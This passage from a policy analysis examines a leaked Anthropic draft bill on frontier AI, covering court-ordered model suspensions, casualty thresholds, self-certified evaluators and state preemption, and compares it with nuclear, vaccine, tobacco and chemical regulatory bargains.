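|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | $200 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 1 time in 4 | $200 million | $250 million | $150 million |

If officials are right one time in 20, waiting for the judge is better for everyone. If they are right one time in four, an immediate suspension is better for society, but the developer still saves $50 million by waiting. A developer can therefore have a good argument for going to court first, yet want to do so in more cases than the public should accept.

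Anthropic had recently lost its newest product for more than two weeks because of a concern it considered minor, so it had reason to believe that officials are often wrong. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concludes more harshly that Anthropic fears officials enforcing rules against it more than it worries about whether they can enforce rules against everyone. The draft gives his view considerable support, since it describes in detail how a court should protect a developer from a mistaken suspension but does much less to protect the public from a mistaken refusal.

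### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded a few days after the leak. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's June policy framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would settle for.

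Cimino has a good defence on liability. He says the draft preserves state common law, under which most injured people would sue. Victims of a disaster could therefore still claim damages, although a state court could not take the model off the market to prevent the disaster. That makes the draft very different from Illinois's SB 3444, and poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid paying for harm.

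His defence of the threshold is weaker. Anthropic did take the numbers directly from California law, as he points out, but there they help determine which risks a developer must plan for and report, so a high number mostly reduces paperwork. In Anthropic's draft the same numbers would determine when a court could stop a model. Officials could not block a model that was about to kill 40 people, even if nobody doubted the danger. Cimino accepted that the thresholds probably needed to be reconsidered.

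He also defended the court's role by comparing it with emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace statute lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so in practice it comes close to allowing a suspension before the arguments are heard. If Anthropic wants a similar power, it should welcome the same kind of emergency order for AI.

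The draft's effect on existing federal powers is less clear. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it does not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both statements could be accurate, because the order against Fable 5 formally restricted who could use the model and left Anthropic to decide how to comply. If so, the draft would not reliably prevent another such order, and preventing one was the strongest reason for Anthropic to want a federal law.

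Amodei later defended court review on more surprising grounds. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion need not follow a disciplined process and may approve too much. An agency that must justify its decisions to a court is often stricter in practice, he said, so a law that sounds lenient may be strict. He acknowledged that Anthropic has some bias but asked critics not to dismiss the argument for that reason.

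The argument is strongest for a licensing system in which officials must approve every model and defend each approval. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could go on sale without approval, and the department would have to justify itself only when it wanted to intervene. Having to go to court might improve the cases it brought, but it would also give busy or timid officials a reason not to bring any.

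### Evaluators and fixed rules

Bullock expects the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's draft, like the Illinois auditors, to compete to be undemanding. The problem would be worse under the draft than in Illinois because the evaluator might be the government's main source of information. Mowshowitz points out that when officials decided whether to go to court, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the only outsider they had inside the company.

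Officials could not correct the problem later because, according to Hashim, the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. States could not do so either, so only Congress could make the rules stronger. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

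This criticism is especially awkward for Anthropic because its co-founder Jack Clark has said AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. A company that expects its technology to change that quickly has a weak case for a law that only Congress can strengthen. Such a law would be very predictable mostly because it would prevent officials from responding to new developments.

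The timing of the draft also fits the theory that developers support weak rules to prevent strong ones. By late September the FRONTIER Act was before Congress, a summer of accidents had increased public concern, and Hashim thought stronger state laws were imminent. He feared that Anthropic's draft would use up a rare chance to pass something better. A legislator who wanted to weaken the FRONTIER Act could have pointed out that even Anthropic was asking for less.

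Amodei denies that this was the aim. He says Anthropic saw the draft as one early contribution to a long process, and was excited that federal legislation might for once do more than override state law. He wrote that he had not read the text because it was not a major effort to pass a bill. The blanks in the document support that description, but the spokesperson's first response, that Congress should act on these policies, does not. Even if Amodei never saw the wording, Anthropic gave it to lawmakers, so it is evidence of what the company was prepared to accept.

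### What Anthropic changed after the leak

Cimino promised to rewrite the override to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. About seven weeks later, Amodei called the original wording too broad and took responsibility for the mistake. But he was not sure Anthropic would write new legislative language. It might instead offer members of Congress an informal framework, and support their bills or try to amend them depending on how well they matched it.

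The company's stated policy had changed a good deal by then. The table compares the leaked draft with Amodei's November essay, using Parekh's summary of the essay and the passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Draft of 29 September | Essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| State safety laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation | States may go further in most areas |
| Who tests models | Evaluators that certify themselves | Government agencies, or outsiders they license |
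| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | Dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards |
| What officials can block | Release or use | Training as well |
| Who decides | A federal court | An agency following a defined process |

Each change moves towards what the critics asked for. Parekh observes that the essay's proposals come close to requiring a licence to train a model, since they would let an agency stop a training run even when no disaster was imminent. A company that wanted only to limit government's power would not propose this.

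But the essay came out six weeks after the leak and four weeks after the Democrats won Congress. Anthropic may have changed its mind because of the criticism, the accidents or the election. Amodei says the ideas on pacing were already in preparation in September and took longer to turn into policy, which is plausible, since he had published the first essay that month. However, the team that wrote the September draft cannot have been acting on a wish to let states go further.

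OpenAI has not made a comparable commitment, and its November essay, as Parekh notes, names no role for government.

### Which provisions serve which purpose

One way to separate the two motives is to imagine a stricter version of each provision. If the stricter version would be just as predictable, wanting predictability cannot explain why a developer prefers the lenient one.

| Provision | Makes rules more predictable | Restrains government |
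|---|---|---|
| National duties to disclose plans and incidents | Yes | No |
| Licensed evaluators | Yes, once officials have written the rules | No |
| Power to write further federal rules | Partly, since the rules can change | No |
| Override of state law | Yes | Yes, the states |
| Court order before a model is blocked | Yes | Yes, federal officials |
| Threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
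| Self-certified evaluators | No | Yes |
| No federal power to set standards | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of ten deaths would be as clear as one of 50, so predictability justifies having a number but not choosing a high one. The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is unclear, because lawyers could argue about whether a disaster six months away qualifies.

The provision for self-certified evaluators is the hardest to defend as a source of stability, and its main attraction is that the evaluator would demand less. A developer that hired a licensed evaluator would know in advance that officials recognised the evaluator's qualifications. With a self-certified one, the developer might pay for an audit and then find that neither the Commerce Department nor a judge took it seriously.

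A federal override of state law both gives developers stability and limits regulation, and how much it does of each depends on what Congress offers in return. The 2025 moratorium would have restrained the states and offered nothing. The FRONTIER Act would restrain them on one subject in exchange for audits by licensed evaluators. Anthropic's draft would have overridden much the same laws in exchange for weaker audits and a power to block models that officials might seldom be able to use. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had insisted since 2024 on a very strong federal standard before any override, but its own draft did not meet that condition.

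The court order is the easiest to justify as a way to provide stability, since after Fable 5 any developer might want an independent judge to review the evidence. But Congress could provide that review without making officials wait for it. For example, it could let them suspend a model for five days, then require them to persuade a judge to extend the suspension. The developer would know the procedure and the deadline, but could lose five days of sales if the suspension was a mistake.

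## What happened when other industries sought regulation

Congress has made bargains of this kind with other industries. Nuclear companies and vaccine makers obtained protection from lawsuits, the largest American cigarette company campaigned for federal oversight of its products, and chemical makers accepted stronger federal rules that partly displaced state ones. These companies' motives are often easier to establish than those of the AI companies, because executives testified to Congress or lawsuits later revealed internal documents.

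### Nuclear power and the Price–Anderson Act

Until 1954 the US government had a monopoly on nuclear power. Congress then opened the business to private companies, but a serious accident could have ruined them, and insurers would cover only $60 million. At congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and equipment makers expressed a "categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on their liability, as Chief Justice Burger recounted in a 1978 Supreme Court opinion.

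The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability at $560 million per nuclear accident, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). The companies would owe nothing beyond that.

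Later amendments improved the terms for the public. Since 1966, victims of a severe radioactive release have had to show only that the radiation caused their losses, not that anyone was careless. In 1975 Congress made reactor owners share the cost of each other's accidents, and by 1982 their promised contributions had replaced the federal money for compensating victims of accidents at large reactors.

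Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must pay up to $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The insurance and these payments total up to $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. But the owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident might wait over six years for all the money.

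The table applies the present limits to accidents of different sizes.

| Accident | Damage to the public | Most the industry would pay | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $71 million | $71 million | Nothing |
| Severe accident at a US plant, lowest estimate | $6 billion | $6 billion | Nothing |
| Severe accident at a US plant, highest estimate | $57 billion | $16 billion | $41 billion |
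| Three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima in 2011 | Over $90 billion | $48 billion | Over $42 billion |

The two middle estimates come from plant owners' own safety analyses. The Fukushima figure comes from media reports, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at over $200 billion. After Three Mile Island, the worst American nuclear accident, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so the scheme has worked well for small accidents but hasn't been tested by a large one.

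The liability limit is an implicit subsidy, because without it reactor owners would have to buy more insurance or bear more risk. Its size is uncertain. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put it at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant, but cautioned that the figure was imprecise. A 1990 academic study gave figures of up to $33 million. Across 95 reactors, the total would be about $57 million a year using the 2008 estimate and more than $3 billion using the highest 1990 figure.

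The economist Anthony Heyes co-wrote a correction that cut the 1990 estimates by a factor of about ten, but in a 2002 article in the policy magazine Regulation, he called both sets of figures unreliable. Both studies calculated the price of full insurance from the premiums that reactor owners already paid. That method works only if insurers know how likely a catastrophe is, and Heyes doubted that anyone knew.

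Heyes also thought the cap weakened owners' reasons to prevent the worst accidents and left more of the prevention to regulators. The lower court in the 1978 case had made a similar criticism. Burger replied that the Act did not relax the government's detailed review of each plant, and that a utility would still suffer enormous losses of its own in an accident.

Sharing the costs may have made plants safer, since each owner can lose money through another's carelessness. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The industry also set up its own inspection body, which once helped remove a utility's top executives by telling the utility's board about warnings the executives had ignored. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk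 at each site, but policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses.

Trout proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, which Congress would set well above what they could pay on their own. Victims would fare far better than under Illinois's SB 3444, which would have required them to prove recklessness or intent.

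The nuclear companies openly wanted to limit their liability. Their threat to stay out of the business was probably sincere, but a company hoping for a cap would have reason to make that threat even if it were bluffing, and Congress could not easily tell the difference. There is little sign that they wanted to hurt competitors within the industry. The cap protected every reactor owner and helped nuclear power compete with coal and gas. It also proved hard to remove. Heyes notes that lawmakers first expected it to last ten years, until the industry was established. In 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

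### Vaccines and the no-fault fund

In the 1980s, lawsuits threatened to drive vaccine makers out of business. Makers of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) vaccine faced only nine product-liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

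Vaccine makers had trouble predicting their liability as well as paying for it. A National Academies committee found that court rulings had left them unsure what they were responsible for beyond making and labelling a vaccine properly. But lawsuits may not explain all the withdrawals. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality also drove companies out of American vaccine markets.

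The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund for people injured by vaccines. A family files its claim against the government, not the manufacturer, and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries known to follow each vaccine and how soon they appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes the vaccine caused it; otherwise the family must prove that it did. A tax of 75 cents a dose pays for the awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). A family unhappy with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds.

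*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) settled how limited those grounds are. Hannah Bruesewitz received her third dose of Wyeth's DTP vaccine in April 1992, soon had several seizures, and was left with lasting disabilities. The special court for vaccine claims rejected her parents' petition because her injuries were not in the table and they had not proved that the vaccine caused them. Her parents then sued Wyeth for failing to sell a safer vaccine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* (2011), Wyeth had a vaccine that seemed to cause fewer reactions. In 1992 officials had approved it only for the fourth and fifth doses, and they did not approve it for the first three until 1996.

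The Supreme Court ruled for Wyeth, six to two. Under the Act, a family can sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning but not over the vaccine's design. Justice Scalia (2011) described this as an exchange in which manufacturers pay for the compensation fund and avoid costly lawsuits. He thought taxing them without that protection would "hardly coax them back into the market". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, feared that nobody would make sure manufacturers kept their designs up to date.

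By August 2026 the fund had compensated 13,310 claims and rejected 13,360, according to HRSA's official *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid claimants about $5 billion, an average of roughly $380,000 each, and lawyers another $650 million, including many whose clients lost. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. The fund compensated about one person for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024.

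The fund has become slower and less generous than those totals suggest. A claim takes two to three years on average. More than 3,400 were pending in September 2025, and the law allows only eight officials to hear them. The award for a death is still $250,000, the sum Congress set in 1986, although prices have roughly tripled since.

The Act did much of what Congress intended for manufacturers. Lederle cut its price for a dose of DTP vaccine from $11.40 in 1986 to $5.41, excluding the tax. The company's representative attributed the cut to the fund and the fall in lawsuits, according to a report of a meeting in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Lederle had an interest in saying so, but it probably would not have halved its price if it still expected ruinous claims.

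The effect on vaccine safety is harder to judge. Wyeth replaced the older DTP vaccine even though the Act protected the company from suits over the design, but it might have developed the new one sooner if it had faced the threat of such suits.

### Why federal approval blocks some lawsuits

The Bruesewitz family lost because the vaccine statute explicitly addressed lawsuits. The statutes in *Riegel v. Medtronic* and *Wyeth v. Levine* did not, so the Supreme Court had to look more closely at what federal officials had approved.

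In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred Charles Riegel's suit against Medtronic over a balloon catheter that burst in his artery during heart surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after its most thorough kind of review, which takes about 1,200 hours on average, and Medtronic could not change the design without the FDA's permission. The Court barred the suit because the federal statute on medical devices forbids states to impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have required a different one.

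The same clause had not protected Medtronic in an earlier case over a pacemaker, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The FDA had allowed the pacemaker on the market because it was similar to existing devices, a check that took about 20 hours on average. The agency had not set safety requirements for the pacemaker's design, so a jury could find the design defective without contradicting the agency.

Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected a Wyeth anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA-approved label warned about the method but did not forbid it. Wyeth had no preemption clause to rely on, so it had to show that it could not have satisfied both the jury and the FDA. In 2009 the Supreme Court found that it could have, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before seeking approval.

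Critics thought the *Levine* decision let juries overrule experts. Pilon complains in *Into the Preemption Thicket Again* that the Court "made a hash of things" and quotes Justice Samuel Alito's objection that the majority had turned a simple malpractice suit into a "frontal assault" on federal drug labelling.

A statute that banned additional state requirements and had officials approve each model in detail would protect a frontier developer best. The same ban would probably do less for a developer that had only published a safety framework, because officials would not have approved any particular design. A developer can also usually make its model safer without permission. In that respect it is more like Wyeth, which could have changed its label, than Medtronic, which could not change its catheter.

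### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, began to support FDA regulation of cigarettes around 2000, after cigarette companies had long fought it. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the agency had no authority over cigarettes and left the matter to Congress. According to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*, some executives worried about the industry's image and wondered whether regulation might improve it, prevent harsher measures later and secure the company's lead over its rivals.

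Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied the industry's internal documents (described in UCSF, 2005). They found that Philip Morris changed its position as part of a broad effort to present itself as socially responsible, and that it ran polls offering people a choice between two extremes, which made the public appear to agree with it.

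Philip Morris gave a different reason in public, saying that the bill would remove uncertainty about regulation, according to a newspaper article archived by the Cato Institute. The two accounts are compatible, and analysts cited by Oneindia (2007) thought the company wanted predictable rules, lower legal risks and protection for its market share.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 let the FDA regulate how companies make and advertise tobacco products. Companies needed permission to sell most new products, but products already on sale in February 2007 could generally stay on the market. The FDA could order companies to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it. The Act left smokers' right to sue unchanged, so if Philip Morris hoped for fewer lawsuits, the Act could help only by improving the company's reputation.

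Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market at the time, and Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, had about 28%. Opponents nicknamed an earlier version of the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". R.J. Reynolds, Reynolds American's cigarette business, called it the "most anti-competitive bill" Congress had passed in decades, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

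The rivals' complaint about advertising makes economic sense. Suppose Philip Morris spends $200 million a year on advertisements and Reynolds spends $150 million, and neither wins customers from the other. If a law bans both campaigns, each company saves its money and keeps its customers, but Reynolds loses its main way of catching up. Philip Morris could therefore gain from a rule that applied equally to every company.

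Some public-health experts shared the rivals' concern. Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, whom Landman quotes, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris". He objected that it protected existing cigarettes while making it harder to introduce new products that might do less harm. The health groups that backed the bill replied that they cared whether it would save lives, not whether a tobacco company liked it. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article, reports that a lobbyist for the American Lung Association was at first cynical about Philip Morris but came to believe that its aims had really changed.

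It is hard to tell whether the Act froze the market as the rivals predicted. Reynolds bought Lorillard, another large cigarette company, in 2015, which changed market shares for reasons unrelated to the Act. Juul, a start-up, came to dominate e-cigarettes within a few years, but it entered the market before 2016, when the FDA began regulating e-cigarettes and the rule on new products first applied to them. Smoking has declined since 2009, but it had been declining for decades before.

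The evidence of self-interest is much better here than for any AI company, because it comes from inside Philip Morris. But to decide whether to pass the bill, legislators still had to weigh its likely health benefits against the harm of protecting the market leader.

### Chemicals and the states

The chemical industry had a weak federal regulator for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made it so hard to restrict a chemical that in 1991 a court struck down most of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) ban on asbestos. *2016 Amendments to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, by the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, says the industry came to want change because the public lost confidence in the EPA, some states passed their own laws, and customers came under pressure to drop certain products. The group complains that this "patchwork" confused businesses.

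Congress spent more than three years on a compromise. The House approved it 403 to 12 and the Senate by voice vote, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2016), a law firm. The EPA got enforceable deadlines, fees from the industry and a duty to review every new chemical before it goes on sale. In return, the law limited what states could do. *Federal Spotlight*, the newsletter of the business group Iowa ABI, welcomed the "clear rules of the road" the law would give manufacturers.

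The law overrides state rules in stages. A state that wants to restrict a solvent can usually do so until the EPA begins a formal evaluation of it. The state must then wait for the evaluation to finish, which may take three years or more. Once the EPA clears or restricts the solvent, the state generally can't adopt its own rule, although K&L Gates lists exceptions, such as rules identical to the federal ones. The law also preserves any restriction a state placed on a chemical before 22 April 2016, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Unraveling the Toxic Substances Control Act Reform Bill* notes.

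States therefore lose their power over a chemical only when federal officials have taken it up. The FRONTIER Act would instead reserve the whole subject of frontier AI to Congress, including dangers that no federal official has examined. Developers that say they only want to avoid conflicting rules should be willing to accept the narrower preemption that applies to chemicals.

The Lautenberg Act gave the public a stronger chemicals regulator. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How our bedrock chemical safety law, the Lautenberg Act, protects us* credits the reform with bans on trichloroethylene, methylene chloride and asbestos, but warns that this progress is now at risk. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026), by a group that campaigns for stricter rules, judges that the law "unduly infringed" state authority but left states able to lead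 on many chemicals, perhaps most. It expects federal work to remain slow.

The reform did not stop injured people from suing chemical companies. It may favour established manufacturers, because the EPA must review a new chemical before it is first sold, while an existing one can stay on the market until the EPA reviews it.

Chemical makers evidently wanted both predictable rules and an end to stricter state laws. They may have accepted a stronger EPA only because Congress would not otherwise restrain the states. If so, the public benefited because legislators demanded something substantial in exchange.

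### How far the comparison goes

Because these four cases were hand-picked, they can't show how often an industry has one motive rather than another. Congress passed a law in each case, so they also leave out industries that asked for protection and were refused. Someone who chose Stigler's airlines and trucking companies instead would form a worse opinion of regulation.

The cases also provide little evidence about whether frontier developers fear their own technology. The nuclear companies feared the cost of an accident, but none of the four industries asked for rules because competition was forcing it to build something that might escape human control. The lack of a precedent for this argument is not evidence that the AI companies are insincere.

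There may be too few frontier developers to copy the nuclear scheme. With 95 reactors in the pool, a promise of $158 million for each raises $15 billion. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise the same amount. Google could afford that, but a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue could not, so a pool meant to protect the public might also keep out competitors.

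AI also changes much faster than reactors or vaccines. Officials took five years to extend approval of Wyeth's newer vaccine from the last two doses to the first three. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with an upgraded version in less than three months. A slow review would protect the public only if developers had to wait for it, and by the time it ended, few people might still want the model.

A more basic difference is that frontier AI has no agreed safety tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. Nuclear regulators review each plant before it operates, and the FDA reviews each vaccine before it goes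 on sale. Those reviews were a large part of the case for limiting lawsuits, and officials do not yet know how to review a frontier model in the same way.
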